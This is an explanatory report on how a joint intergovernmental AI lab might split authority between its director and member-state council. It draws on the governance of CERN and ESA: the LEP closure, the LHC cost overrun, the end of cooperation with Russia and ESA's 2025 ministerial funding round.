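# The director-general and the member states in a joint AI lab

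## What a director and a council each control

A joint AI lab is a laboratory that several states own, fund and oversee together to develop advanced AI models. None is operating yet. Proposals for one usually borrow the name of CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states founded in 1954 to build machines none of them could afford alone. The phrase "CERN for AI" now covers rather different institutions. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, considered a body that would mainly study the safety of models that companies build. In *The European Commission is playing with words*, Irgens and Hoos call for a research centre big enough to end Europe's dependence on AI from elsewhere.

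The nearest thing to a joint lab is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which seven European states and the European Commission launched on 2 December 2026. The French presidency's press release *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) describes a non-profit research lab with more than €1 billion to start. Private partners, including the chipmaker AMD, have promised €800 million over five years. The participating countries plan to add 100 million hours a year on graphics processors, the chips that train AI models, equal to roughly 11,400 chips running continuously. Because companies are providing most of the cash and states mostly computing time, EFAI fits the definition of a joint AI lab only loosely. Its legal body still awaits approval, and Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the second quarter of 2027 as the expected start.

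The governments that fund a joint AI lab must decide what its director-general may do without asking them. It is best to decide this early, because the founding treaty usually fixes the director-general's main powers and treaties are hard to change. For example, an amendment to CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) needs written acceptance from every member state.

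Published proposals divide control differently. *Frontier AI initiative*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), recommends a leader with both technical standing and political skill, and governing bodies that do not wait for consensus. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes a project to build artificial general intelligence, or AI about as capable as people in all areas. The United States would run it day to day, and other countries would have real influence over only a few decisions. In CFG's *Building CERN for AI*, two expert boards guide the lab while "ultimate control" stays with the member countries. That phrase does little to settle who would decide what, because a council with the final say on everything can still decide very little if it meets rarely and the director sets its agenda.

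No joint AI lab has a record to examine, so the evidence has to come from other kinds of organisation. CERN and the European Space Agency (ESA) run large scientific programmes, and ITER is building an experimental fusion reactor in southern France. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check whether states keep their promises about dangerous technology. Intelsat built the first global satellite communications network. None closely resembles an AI lab, but in all of them governments had to share control of something valuable with the person they put in charge.

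### The parts of an international organisation

Usually, a group of states signs a treaty that creates the organisation and defines its purpose. A member state is one that has joined by treaty and votes in the organisation's council. The council consists of member-state representatives and oversees the director-general, the appointed head of the organisation. The IAEA and Intelsat call their councils the Board of Governors, and the IAEA's has seats for only some of the members. This report calls the head of a joint AI lab the "director", whatever title the founders choose. The staff are international civil servants, who serve the organisation alone and may not take instructions from any government.

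At CERN each member state has one vote, while other organisations weight votes by contribution, equity or some other measure. Under either system, a state's power to block decisions often matters as much as its power to get them passed. A blocking minority is the smallest group of votes that can stop a decision under a given rule. In a council of nine equal members that needs a two-thirds majority to act, four votes are enough.

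A director's executive independence is the range of decisions the director can take without the council's prior consent and without the council easily reversing them later. If a director can sign a contract but the council can easily cancel it, the power to sign gives the director little independence.

Some decisions in an AI lab are unusually hard to reverse. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and whoever holds them can run the model. Unlike a particle accelerator, they are stored as a file that can be copied. If a director gives a copy to one government, the council can't reliably get it back by a later vote. Deployment, which means putting a trained model into use inside or outside the lab, is largely the same. A council can order the lab to switch a model off, but the model may already have done things that nobody can undo.

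### Agents and trustees

Political scientists commonly describe the member states of a joint lab as principals and its director as their agent. The states hire a director because they lack the time and expertise to do the job themselves. Council delegates are mostly officials with other duties, and the CERN convention requires only one council meeting a year. Delegating creates a problem, because the director is at the lab every day and soon knows far more about it than the states do.

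The director, as the council's agent, may have different aims from the council. A director may care about scientific reputation, a larger budget or a second term, or may sincerely disagree with the council about what the lab is for. If a training run, the long computation that produces a model, finishes six months late, the council will struggle to tell whether bad luck or bad management caused the delay. If tests find a dangerous ability in the model, the council can respond only if somebody tells it.

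The founders need to keep the director close to their wishes without spending too much time and effort on oversight. They can vet candidates, demand reports, send auditors, withhold money and, as a last resort, dismiss the director. These controls take time and slow the lab down, and at some point the council is back to doing the work it wanted to delegate. Council members may also disagree with one another, which lets the director pick any course that no sufficient majority would overturn. Two directors with identical formal powers may therefore have very different freedom in practice, depending on how united their councils are.

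The trustee account starts from another worry, which is that states founding a lab together distrust each other as well as the director. A small member wants assurance that the lab will not become an arm of its largest member's government, and that every member receives the same test results. Even a diligent director can give that assurance only if no single state commands them. Giandomenico Majone, a political scientist who studied the European Union, argued in 2001 that delegating to save effort calls for an obedient agent, while delegating to make a promise believable calls for someone who can refuse instructions.

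Advocates of a CERN for AI seem to mean something like this when they praise CERN's independence, as CESAER did on behalf of Europe's technical universities in *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026). Chatham House argues that CERN is better shielded from political pressure than any national lab because it has the legal immunities of an intergovernmental organisation and direct contributions from governments. This seems right about the immunities but more doubtful about the money, because a government that pays directly can also threaten to stop paying.

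An older objection to the idea of a trustee is that nobody is really neutral. In 1960 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev proposed replacing the UN Secretary-General with three people, one each for the Western, Soviet and non-aligned states. The following year he told the columnist Walter Lippmann that there were neutral countries but no neutral men. Dag Hammarskjöld, the Secretary-General at the time, replied in a 1961 lecture at Oxford that an official could have sympathies so long as he knew what they were and kept them out of his decisions.

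That reply is convincing where there is a rule to apply, because a director can share out computing time by an agreed formula whatever their politics. It is less convincing when the mandate is vague, and a mandate to decide whether a model is safe enough to deploy may be about as vague as any.

How far the two accounts conflict depends on what the founders fear most. They should keep tight control over the director if they mainly fear that the director will pursue private aims. But tight control lets whichever members have the votes or money to exercise it run the lab, so it is dangerous if the founders mainly fear each other.

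### The rule against taking instructions

Most international organisations try to address both fears with a single clause that forbids officials to take instructions from governments. The practice began with the League of Nations. Its first Secretary-General, the British diplomat Eric Drummond, hired a single international staff rather than national teams that each answered to their own government. In a 1920 report adopted by the League's Council, the British statesman Arthur Balfour called the staff "the servants only of the League of Nations". The League's staff regulations later forbade them to seek or receive instructions from any outside authority.

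Those rules restricted the officials but not their governments. In 1927 Mussolini's government required Italians to get its permission before taking a post in an international organisation, and to resign if it told them to. Even an Italian official who followed every League rule therefore depended on his government to keep his post.

The UN Charter closed part of this gap in 1945 by binding member states as well as officials. Under Article 100, the Secretary-General and staff may not seek or receive instructions from any government or other authority outside the organisation. Each member state also undertakes to respect the "exclusively international character" of these officials' responsibilities and not to try to influence them.

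Later founders copied this clause in nearly identical form at CERN (1953), ESA (1975) and ITER (2006), and each version binds the member states as well as the staff. The IAEA statute of 1956 has a similar clause, but it also requires staff to protect industrial secrets and other confidential information they learn through their work, and it defines "staff" to include guards. A joint AI lab might want to copy both provisions, because its most valuable possession could be stolen on a few disks.

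The clause bars instructions from outside the organisation, so a director is still bound by the council, which is inside it. The same article of the IAEA statute places the Director General "subject to the control of the Board of Governors" and bars instructions from "any source external to the Agency". A single government can therefore direct the head of the agency only by winning a vote. The director can be both agent and trustee because he or she answers to the members collectively, not individually.

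The exact wording may matter more for an AI lab than it has elsewhere. CERN's clause covers "any government" and "any authority external to the Organization", and a company is arguably not an authority. The IAEA's "any source" plainly includes companies. Chatham House worries that large technology firms could capture a CERN for AI, and EFAI expects most of its early cash from private partners. If those partners got seats on EFAI's governing body, even the broader wording would not help, since they would no longer be external.

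The clause also names no penalty for a government that pressures an official, and governments have done so. In 1952 and 1953, with Article 100 in force, the first UN Secretary-General, Trygve Lie, dismissed American staff who had refused to answer a US Senate subcommittee's questions about subversive activities. The UN's administrative tribunal later ruled for a number of them, but they had already lost their jobs. The clause does little to prevent pressure through reappointment. Although a member state may not tell a director what to do, it may vote against a second term without explaining why.

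### Six questions for every case

A no-instructions clause is thus a poor guide to how independent a director really is, since organisations with almost the same clause have had very different directors. Six other questions get closer to it:

1. Who sets the programme?
2. Who controls the money?
3. Who picks senior staff?
4. Who controls what the council learns?
5. Who appoints and renews the director?
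6. Who can remove the director, and by what vote?

The programme is the list of things the organisation will do. In an AI lab, it covers which models to train, how large to make them, and for what purpose. The director's control over the programme depends on how much detail the council approves. The director decides nearly everything if the council approves only "a programme of research on reliable models", and very little if it approves each training run.

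Whoever controls the money often decides the programme in practice, whatever the treaty says. This control extends beyond the yearly budget vote, because states may contribute equipment or services instead of cash, which leaves the director dependent on things the members still hold. EFAI's public computing time could work this way. If the hours are on national machines, a government with a complaint might not need to win a vote, because it could deliver its share late.

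Control over staffing matters because a director whose deputies owe their posts to national governments will have trouble doing anything those governments dislike. The rules differ even between organisations of the same era. At CERN the council appoints staff on the director's recommendation, whereas at the IAEA the director is responsible for appointments.

The principal-agent account is most useful for understanding what the council learns. Every director has to report, so the harder question is whether the council has any other source of information, such as its own auditors or scientific advisers, or staff who may speak to it directly. Without one, the director's control of information can make up for weak formal powers. In an AI lab, this would apply above all to the results of safety tests, which the staff will see first and few delegates could interpret without help.

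States can act on the director personally through appointment and removal. A renewable term gives governments more influence than a single fixed term, because every few years they can offer the director another. Removal depends on the grounds allowed as well as the vote required. A council may be allowed to dismiss a director only for cause, meaning on stated grounds such as misconduct, or at its discretion, in which case disagreement is enough. CERN's convention allows dismissal at the council's discretion but requires the votes of two thirds of all the member states, so a director there can lose the confidence of most of the council and still keep the job.

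## CERN: a scientific director under a council that approves programmes

CERN had 20 member states in 2001, so dismissing its director-general took 14 votes. Seven states could keep him in office by voting no or abstaining. That autumn a delegate told him to resign. He served the remaining two years of his term, but under much closer supervision. Formally, the member governments decide nearly everything at CERN. In practice, scientists have more say than the formal rules suggest, but less than they would in a lab where governments pay and scientists decide, which is how people who want an AI lab modelled on CERN often describe it.

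### What the council decides

Article II of CERN's convention limits it to pure, fundamental research and rules out work for military requirements. CERN must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. Two thirds of all member states must approve each new programme. The council defines the programme at the same time, including its finances and management, and any later change to that definition needs the same majority.

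The council can go into as much detail as it likes when it approves programmes. But the programmes listed in Article II are mostly machines, such as a proton accelerator "for energies above ten gigaelectronvolts". The list doesn't specify which particles to look for or which experiments get beam time. In a joint AI lab that copied this approach, the council would approve a computing cluster of a certain size and leave the training runs to the staff.

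Under Article V, the council sets policy in scientific, technical and administrative matters, adopts the budget, reviews spending and decides how many staff CERN needs. The director-general must submit budget estimates by 1 September each year and cannot move money between the main headings without permission from the Finance Committee, on which every member state sits. The rules of procedure that CERN (2023) adopted for its council list the majority for each kind of decision. With the 20 members of 2001, they work out as follows if everyone votes:

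| Decision | Majority | Votes needed | Votes that can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit a member, amend the convention | All member states | 20 | 1 |
| Adopt or change a programme | Two thirds of all member states | 14 | 7 |
| Appoint or dismiss the director-general | Two thirds of all member states | 14 | 7 |
| Adopt the budget | Two thirds of those voting | 14 | 7 |
| Most other matters | Simple majority of those voting | 11 | 10 |

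Large contributors have extra weight in the Finance Committee, which must consider some proposals before the council votes. The voting notice on CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the fifty-sixth financial year 2010* (2011) shows that a recommendation from the committee needed a simple majority of states that together paid at least 51% of all contributions. If a proposal fails to get a recommendation it needs, the council discusses it and sends it back, and can vote only after the committee has reconsidered it. A few large contributors could therefore delay a proposal but not block it permanently.

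Under Article VI, the council appoints the director-general for "a defined period", usually five years. ESA's founders later used a nearly identical clause. The council votes on appointments and reappointments by secret ballot, so a director-general who wants a second term may not learn which governments opposed it. Dismissal and reappointment both require a two-thirds majority, so seven of 20 states could keep a director-general in office during a term or deny him or her a second one.

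CERN's council has the formal power to appoint all staff, but under the *Staff Rules and Regulations* (2007) it appoints only the directors and heads of department and delegates every other appointment to the director-general. It can only accept or refuse the people the director-general recommends for these posts, so it cannot impose a deputy. Removing a senior colleague is harder, because the staff rules require the director-general to consult a board of three people named by the council's president before dismissing one for poor work.

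Governments still press for jobs for their nationals. The staff rules require the director-general to strive for a fair spread of nationalities among people of the highest competence. *The shift to Conscious hiring at CERN* (Purvis, 2024) quotes Fabiola Gianotti, then director-general, as saying that several states with few nationals on the staff had openly suggested their support for CERN's next collider might depend on getting more posts. Such a threat probably does not breach the clause against influencing staff in their duties, but it is aimed at a power that formally belongs to the director-general.

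### Who sets the direction of research

Nearly every proposal that reaches the council comes from the director-general. Favre's *Overview of the Governance Structure of CERN*, a set of slides from the organisation's legal service, lists preparing proposals "in all domains" among the director-general's main functions. The director-general is also the council's secretary, helps its president draw up the agenda and attends even its closed sessions. A member state that wants to put its own paper before the council must ask the president and the director-general in writing at least a month ahead. Delegates can amend proposals, but they usually start from a text that the management wrote.

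The director-general is limited in what he or she can propose, though, because most of the scientists who use CERN work for other employers. Favre counted about 3,200 employees and about 13,000 associated personnel in 2017. Most of the associates belong to universities and institutes in their own countries and come to CERN to do experiments. These outside teams propose the experiments. Committees of experts, such as the one for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), examine the proposals, and a Research Board under the director-general decides which to approve.

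The council gets separate advice from the Scientific Policy Committee, which comments on research priorities, the management's medium-term plan and senior appointments. Under the committee's terms of reference (CERN, 2023), appointed members serve a single four-year term, do not represent any country and cannot belong to a national delegation. The committee can meet without the director-general, and its chair reports directly to the council. The chairs of the experiment committees are also members, so the committee is not fully detached from the laboratory, but it still gives delegates another source of advice if they doubt the director-general's scientific judgement.

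Decisions about the next big machine start even further from the director-general, with the European strategy for particle physics, which the council updates every several years. Physicists across Europe send in ideas, and a group with members from the national communities and large laboratories drafts recommendations for the council to adopt. By the time a director-general asks for a new collider, the people who would use it have usually debated the alternatives at length.

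According to CERN's *Our Governance*, each member state sends one delegate from its government administration and one to represent its national scientific interests, and the council aims for near-unanimity even where a simple majority would be enough.

### The closure of LEP

In 2000 this system faced a question the scientists could not settle. The Large Electron–Positron collider (LEP) occupied a 27-kilometre tunnel near Geneva that CERN needed for the much more powerful LHC. The council had already given LEP one extra year. That summer ALEPH, one of its four experiments, recorded a few collisions that might have produced the Higgs boson, the last undiscovered particle in the standard theory of particle physics. According to CERN's *LEP shuts down after eleven years of forefront research* (2000), the management moved the shutdown from the end of September to 2 November. Just before the new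 date, a second experiment, L3, found another candidate.

Many LEP physicists wanted to run the collider for another year. Luciano Maiani, then the director-general, describes the choice in *The LHC Timeline*, an oral history (Maiani and Bonolis, 2017). Contractors digging for the LHC were due to break into the tunnel early in 2001, and CERN would have had to pay them to wait. In total, the delay would have cost about 120 million Swiss francs.

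Three committees considered the question between 3 and 7 November, and none reached a consensus. The New York Times' *Far From Florida, a Cliffhanger Recount in Physics* carried a report that the Research Board had split nine to nine with one abstention, but CERN would not confirm it. Maiani and his directors then decided to close LEP and announced the decision on 8 November. According to Physics World, technical staff learned of it from the press release.

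Maiani seems to have made up his mind before his advisers had finished. Maiani and Cashmore (2022), in *Higgs10*, quote a letter he had written to the chair of the Scientific Policy Committee by 4 November. He feared that after another year the signal would reach only 3.5 to 4 sigma, and wrote, "I am not going to go this way." Sigma measures how unlikely it is that chance alone produced a result, and physicists conventionally claim a discovery at five. The minutes of the LEP Experiments Committee, from CERN (2000), contain a more hopeful projection of about 5.3 sigma after a run in 2001, provided the signal was real. Few government delegates could have judged which projection was more reliable.

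Maiani was defending a plan that the council had already approved, so this does not prove that the director-general was very powerful. He offered to take the risk of running LEP for another year if the council would provide the 120 million francs, and it told him to find the money himself. On 17 November the Committee of Council, a restricted meeting of the delegates, backed him "in the absence of a consensus to change the existing programme". The full council approved the closure in December. Maiani's plan would therefore stand unless the states agreed on an alternative. A director-general who wanted to keep LEP running would have had to find the money and persuade the council to change its schedule.

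The scientists as a group did not get their way either, since hundreds of them had fought the closure of LEP. Some accused Maiani of giving the Americans the chance to find the Higgs first, at their Tevatron collider near Chicago, in return for their help with the LHC. He was probably right about the physics. A fuller analysis in spring 2001 put the combined signal at 2.3 sigma, and in 2012 the LHC experiments found the Higgs at a mass beyond LEP's reach.

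### The LHC cost overrun

Less than a year later, Maiani faced a much more serious problem, this time over money. It began in December 1996, when the council approved construction of the full LHC and cut CERN's budget at the same meeting. Germany had asked for lower contributions to help pay for reunification, and other governments wanted the same reduction. Maiani puts the cut at 600 to 700 million francs over the construction period, while his research director, Roger Cashmore, put it at 900 million. According to Maiani, everybody "immediately forgot about the cut". The LHC budget had no reserve for unexpected costs.

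In the summer of 2001 the bids for the LHC's magnets came in about 30% higher than expected. Maiani had his staff add up everything the project still needed, and on 19 September he told the Finance Committee that it would cost 850 million francs more than planned. The approved budget was 2.6 billion, according to Physics Today's *CERN Grapples with LHC Cost Hike* (2001). About 480 million of the increase, or 18% of the budget, was for items in the original LHC plan. The rest covered computing, detectors and other expenses that CERN had expected to absorb elsewhere. Maiani also showed the committee some future research costs, which took the increase past a billion. The Dutch delegate asked him to resign immediately. Ian Halliday, a British delegate, asked how CERN had got into this "without warning us earlier".

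One reason is that Maiani himself had not known everything. The LHC's project leader, Lyn Evans, had spent 120 million francs on prototypes with the previous director-general's permission. The laboratory's general budget was supposed to cover that cost, but it was charged to the LHC instead, and Maiani found out only during the 2001 review. The council therefore depended on the director for information, and he depended on his project managers. The auditors required by the convention were not much help, because their main task is to certify that past spending matched the budget, which it can do every year even as the cost of finishing a project rises.

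Some delegates suspected a problem of priorities as well as one of information. Hermann Schunck, a German official and vice-president of the council, complained that the management had started new programmes despite the tight budget. Halliday objected to one in particular, a beam of neutrinos sent from CERN to the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy. In Physics Today's *CERN Outlines Plan to Pay for LHC* (2002), he complained that a lower priority had received funding while the LHC was "passing the bowl around". Maiani had championed the beam even before he took office, but Italy, France, Germany and Belgium had all made extra contributions to it, so the director was an agent following aims that some members shared.

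The council kept its director but tightened its oversight. On 14 December 2001 it adopted a budget of 1,060 million francs for 2002 but froze 53 million of it until the management produced a plan, according to CERN (2001). It also set up an external review under Robert Aymar, the head of ITER. Aymar chose the other eight reviewers, who included finance officials as well as physicists, from the member states' nominees. CERN's announcement describes the review as the director-general's proposal, but Maiani remembers that delegates discussed it at length and that he came to accept it, "even at the risk of putting Management under external control".

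In June 2002 the reviewers reported that the LHC was technically sound and put the blame squarely on CERN's managers, according to Physics Today's *Recipe for LHC Success* (2002). They made about 20 recommendations, including that CERN count staff salaries in the cost of its projects, which it had never done. CERN also began to compare money spent with work completed, a method called earned-value management. CERN Courier, the laboratory's own magazine, conceded that a project as large as the LHC had needed new monitoring and control systems at every level.

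Most of the missing money came from CERN itself. Management planned to save about 500 million francs over eight years, largely by cutting other research. About 1,200 staff demonstrated against the plan in March 2002. The LHC's start slipped two years to 2007, which spread out the payments. The European Investment Bank lent €300 million. Higher contributions from the member states looked unlikely throughout, although Switzerland advanced 90 million francs of its future dues.

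Maiani thinks the reviewers mainly certified for the council that his own proposals were sound. He has a reputation to protect, but Physics Today also found the recommendations consistent with what the management and its internal task forces had already worked out. If so, the council needed a plan it could believe more than it needed new ideas, and only an outsider could supply one. A director whose figures the council no longer trusts can do very little, so the review probably restored some of Maiani's freedom.

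The council never voted on Maiani's dismissal, and it is unclear whether 14 states would have supported it. Early in 2002 he said he did not want an extension, because his wife was seriously ill. At the end of that year the council elected Aymar, its own reviewer, to succeed him from January 2004.

### The end of cooperation with Russia

In the LEP case the member states let the management decide and then endorsed the result, but they decided on relations with Russia themselves. Russia was an observer at CERN, not a member, and its institutes took part in experiments under a cooperation agreement. On 8 March 2022, two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the council suspended Russia's observer status (Physics Today, *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine*, 2024). The council took further measures that June, and in December 2023 it decided to let the agreements with Russia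 and Belarus expire.

If the council had failed to agree this time, Russia would have stayed in, because such agreements renew for another five years unless one side gives written notice at least six months before they expire. CERN (2023) published notice that cooperation would end on 27 June 2024 with Belarus and on 30 November 2024 with Russia. The experimental teams kept control of a smaller decision, and in spring 2023 they chose to leave the names of Russian institutes off the author lists of their papers.

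Physicists could advise on what the experiments would lose, but whether to accept that loss because of a war was a foreign policy decision. The council made an exception for the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research, an international laboratory in Dubna, near Moscow, which had its own agreement with CERN.

### Mark Thomson and the next collider

The British physicist Mark Thomson started a five-year term as director-general on 1 January 2026. The council had chosen him in November 2024, according to Nikhef's *CERN Council selects Mark Thomson as next Director-General* (2024). The largest question of his term is whether to build the Future Circular Collider, a much bigger successor to the LHC that would cost about €16 billion.

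The advisory system has largely finished its work. *Can CERN’s $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?* (Feresin, 2026) described the science as settled but not the funding. *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth* (Canelli, 2026) found the scientific case clear but construction "far from guaranteed". In October, WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) still predicted difficult negotiations over funding.

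Thomson can refine the design, propose a way to pay for it and try to persuade governments. He made an inaugural visit to the Swiss capital in August, as E2's *CERN’s new Director-General visits Bern* (2026) reports, and his directorate has a director for stakeholder relations. But he cannot commit CERN to the project. If the council treats the collider as a new programme, two thirds of all member states must approve it. Even that might not secure enough money, because under the convention each state chooses which programmes to join and pays only for those. If 14 of 20 governments approved the collider, the other six could still decline to pay. The governments Thomson has to persuade would also decide whether he gets a second term.

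### Why governments trust CERN's scientists

CERN partly supports the claim that scientists can be left to run things. Scientists choose the experiments and shape the proposals that reach the council, and in 2000 the director-general settled a bitter scientific dispute almost alone. But governments had fixed the programme and budget within which he decided, and when the budget fell short, they froze part of the next one and sent in reviewers.

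The nature of CERN's work also makes it easier for governments to trust the scientists. CERN publishes its results, so a state that loses an argument over a collider still learns what the collider finds at the same time as everyone else, and no member can gain much of a lead by having a friend in the director's office. The ban on military work gives defence ministries less reason to take an interest. Since the 1950s, the members have also shared roughly the same goal of studying particles at higher and higher energies, so they have less need to watch a director who shares it.

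CERN's directors-general and the council's delegates have also tended to know each other. Maiani had run Italy's nuclear physics institute, represented Italy on the council and served as the council's president before he became director-general. Thomson had led the British research council that pays the United Kingdom's contribution to CERN. Such careers probably make trust easier. They may also make delegates slow to ask awkward questions, although there is no evidence in the record that this caused the surprise of 2001.

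Openness helped CERN's council judge the physics more than the costs. In 2000 delegates could hear from many physicists about the LEP signal, because scientists from their own countries had worked on the experiments, but a year later those same scientists could not have told them what the magnets would cost. A joint AI lab might have to keep its model weights and some of its test results secret, and its members might well have military uses in mind. Its council would then know as little about the lab's science as CERN's council knew about the LHC's costs in the summer of 2001.

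## ESA: a director who must assemble paying coalitions

The European Space Agency appoints and dismisses its director-general under almost the same rules as CERN does, but its director-general has less control over what the organisation does. Governments pay for most of ESA's work one programme at a time, and each can decline the programmes it does not want. To put a cargo lander on the Moon, for example, the director-general must find enough governments willing to pay for one.

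ESA develops satellites, rockets and spacecraft, largely through contracts with European companies. It has 23 member states. ESA's official biography *Josef Aschbacher* puts the agency's workforce at 6,000 and its annual budget at €8 billion. Aschbacher, an Austrian, is the current director-general.

### Powers under Article XII

Article XII of ESA's founding treaty, which the United Nations published as *Convention for the establishment of a European Space Agency* (1975), sets the rules on the director-general. As at CERN, appointing or dismissing the director-general takes the votes of two thirds of all member states. ESA has 23 members, so 16 must agree, and any eight can block a decision. The article requires no grounds for dismissal. When the post is vacant, the council may delay filling it and appoint an acting head with whatever powers it chooses. Governments that wanted a weaker chief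 executive could therefore have one temporarily without amending the treaty.

The director-general runs the agency "in accordance with the directives issued by the Council" and attends its meetings without a vote. Article XII also allows the director-general to submit proposals for programmes, which is the most important part of the job. The role described in ESA's vacancy notice *Post of Director General* (2014) includes preparing programmes, recommending objectives to the member states and making trade-offs within the budget before the council sees it. Under the council's published rules of procedure, the director-general also drafts the agenda, acts as the council's secretary and prepares the minutes, which delegations can check against a tape recording.

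As at CERN, the council appoints senior managers only on the director-general's recommendation. At ESA, it also needs that recommendation to dismiss them. Both decisions require two thirds of all member states, so the director-general cannot remove a deputy without 16 votes. These appointments come up often. In June 2026, according to ESA (2026), the member states appointed new heads of finance and of strategy, and ESA announced two more appointments that October. The council had already renewed the heads of science and of technology in March for second four-year terms. ESA says these run into 2031, two years after Aschbacher's own term ends.

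The council also gets its own information about the agency's finances from an audit commission, whose members the states nominate, preferably from their own senior officials. The commission must report on how economically the agency manages its funds as well as on whether spending matched the budget. Before the LHC overrun, CERN's auditors mainly checked whether spending matched the budget.

### Mandatory and optional programmes

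Every member state must pay towards ESA's mandatory activities, which include studies of future projects, technology research and a scientific programme of space telescopes and planetary probes. Contributions follow national income, and no state has to pay more than 25% of the total. A simple majority of the members can approve the activities, but the members must agree unanimously on the sum available for each five-year period, so any one of the 23 governments can block an increase. In a speech published by ESA (2025), Aschbacher told ministers that the science programme had long had "almost zero net growth". The unanimity rule is probably part of the reason.

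Mandatory activities take up only about 20% of the budget, according to The Space Review's *A big win for European space* (2025). Under the convention, an optional programme goes through these steps:

1. The chair of the council sends the proposal to all member states.
2. A majority of all member states accepts it as an ESA programme.
3. States that do not want to take part have three months to declare that they are not interested.
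4. The remaining states sign a declaration that sets out the programme's phases, its expected cost and what each of them will pay.
5. From then on, only the participating states normally vote on matters that concern the programme alone.

A government can support a proposal at the second step and decline to pay at the third. A council majority therefore helps the director-general little unless the right governments also subscribe. Starting a new phase of the programme later requires the support of two thirds of the participants, who must together provide at least two thirds of the contributions. A state that pays more than a third can therefore stop the next phase from going ahead as planned, although the others may agree to continue without it.

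Participants may also withdraw if costs rise more than 20% above the agreed figure. CERN's LHC exceeded its approved budget by about 18% or about 33%, depending on which costs one counts. Under ESA's rule, the method of counting might have decided whether governments could withdraw.

### Contracts that follow contributions

Governments subscribe partly because their own companies get the work. ESA calls this geographical return, and Annex V of the convention measures it with a return coefficient:

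return coefficient = a state's share of the value of ESA contracts ÷ its share of contributions

If a state pays 10% of the contributions and its companies win 7% of the contracts, its return coefficient is 0.7. The ideal is 1, and the council cannot set the minimum below 0.8. The calculation weights contracts by their technological interest, so a large order for routine work may not satisfy a government.

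The director-general can award most contracts without asking the council, but must get advance approval for the purchasing plan behind any especially large one. If a state is below the minimum return at a three-yearly review, the director-general must propose a remedy. If the imbalance lasts another year, the director-general must propose corrective measures that take priority over the agency's normal contracting rules. A cheaper or better supplier may then lose a contract because of where it is based. In practice, every member state gets a return of between 0.9 and 0.95 over five years, according to European Spaceflight's *ESA Director General Reaffirms Geo-Return Policy as “Fundamental”*.

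Critics say the policy makes projects slower and more expensive. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, blamed it in a report for the European Union for making Europe's rocket industry slow to adapt. The argument for keeping it is that governments may pay less without a guarantee of contracts, as SpaceNews reported when the council agreed to loosen the rules in June 2024. Both arguments seem right, so letting a director-general choose suppliers freely might make projects faster and cheaper but also leave less money to fund them.

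ESA has since tried choosing companies before asking governments for money, in a programme to help new rocket companies called the European Launcher Challenge. De Selding reports in *Placing new emphasis on competitiveness, ESA to relax GEO return rules* that some industry officials doubted governments would accept the looser rules. ESA preselected five companies in the summer of 2025 and let the member states decide which to support.

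ESA's *Subscription to optional programmes at the CM25* (2025) is the final record of what each government promised that November. France put all of its €179 million into the French company MaiaSpace, and Spain put all of its €169 million into the Spanish company PLD Space. Germany gave about 98% of its €363 million to two German companies. The French minister, Philippe Baptiste, had told the same meeting that Europe should give up its "pipe dreams, starting with georeturn". ESA had gained the power to exclude companies it thought too weak, but governments still directed their money to companies from their own countries.

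### The ministerial council of November 2025

About every three years, ministers take their delegates' places on the council and decide how much to subscribe. When they met in Bremen on 26 and 27 November 2025, Aschbacher asked them for €22.254 billion over three years. His staff had worked on the plan with national delegates for more than a year, and he called it "tailored to your national priorities and financial realities". He said the Ramses spacecraft would go to the asteroid Apophis, which will pass close to Earth in 2029, "if Ramses is funded".

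After the speeches, governments pledged money in several closed rounds and negotiated between rounds. By the second afternoon they had promised €22.067 billion, or 99% of the request. ESA (2025) later revised the total to €22.3 billion. Aschbacher said such meetings usually raised 90% to 92% of the request, according to Payload's *ESA secures record funding levels at 2025 Council of Ministers* (2025). In 2022 ESA had asked for €18.5 billion and received €16.9 billion.

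The total does not show the large differences between programmes. The amounts below are in millions of euros at 2025 prices. The amount requested for the Launcher Challenge comes from The Space Review, and the other figures come from ESA's subscription record.

| Programme | Requested | Subscribed | Share of request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and robotic exploration | 3,773 | 2,976 | 79% |
| FutureEO (Earth-observation research) | 1,904 | 1,800 | 95% |
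| Secure communications, third part | 550 | 355 | 65% |
| European Launcher Challenge | under 500 | 902 | over 180% |
| First phase of a surveillance satellite system | 100 | 167 | 167% |

Exploration was €797 million short, while the Launcher Challenge had over €400 million more than Aschbacher had asked for. With a single budget, he could have moved the surplus to exploration, but the two programmes had different groups of subscribers, and the money stayed where governments had put it. European Spaceflight's *Exploration and the UK Emerge as the Biggest Losers of CM25* (2025) reports that when a programme gets too much or too little, the agency revises its spending plan and then discusses it with the member states.

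Governments also directed spending within programmes. Italy and France assigned all their exploration money to particular headings, such as the Moon or Mars. Germany promised €885 million, more than either, but assigned only €60 million of it. The other €825 million probably gave Aschbacher more discretion than anything in Article XII did.

States cut some proposals, and others relied almost entirely on one state for money. The participants in Moonlight, a plan for communications and navigation around the Moon, dropped its new ASSIGN component, and France and Germany paid nothing towards Moonlight. Spain alone paid the €325 million for one group of Earth-observation satellites. The United Kingdom promised €90 million to FutureEO, but €83.5 million of that came from money it had earlier set aside for TRUTHS, a climate satellite. A state can therefore move money it has already subscribed, although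 other participants sometimes have to approve the transfer.

The largest change of direction came from the governments, which had asked Aschbacher to prepare European Resilience from Space, a programme of satellites for both civil and military use. ESA's convention limits it to "exclusively peaceful purposes", and the member states debated at length whether the programme was allowed. They concluded that ESA could do defence work as long as it was, in the words of the council's chair, "nothing aggressive". The director-general wrote the proposal, but he could hardly have made that decision for them.

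Aschbacher did get much of what he wanted. Ministers funded Ramses and agreed unanimously to raise the science budget by 3.5% a year above inflation. He is now trying again on exploration, with a new proposal that the council discussed in October 2026 and ministers are due to consider in Rome on 15 December. According to ESA, funding decisions will wait until the next full ministerial meeting, in 2028.

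### How Aschbacher got the job

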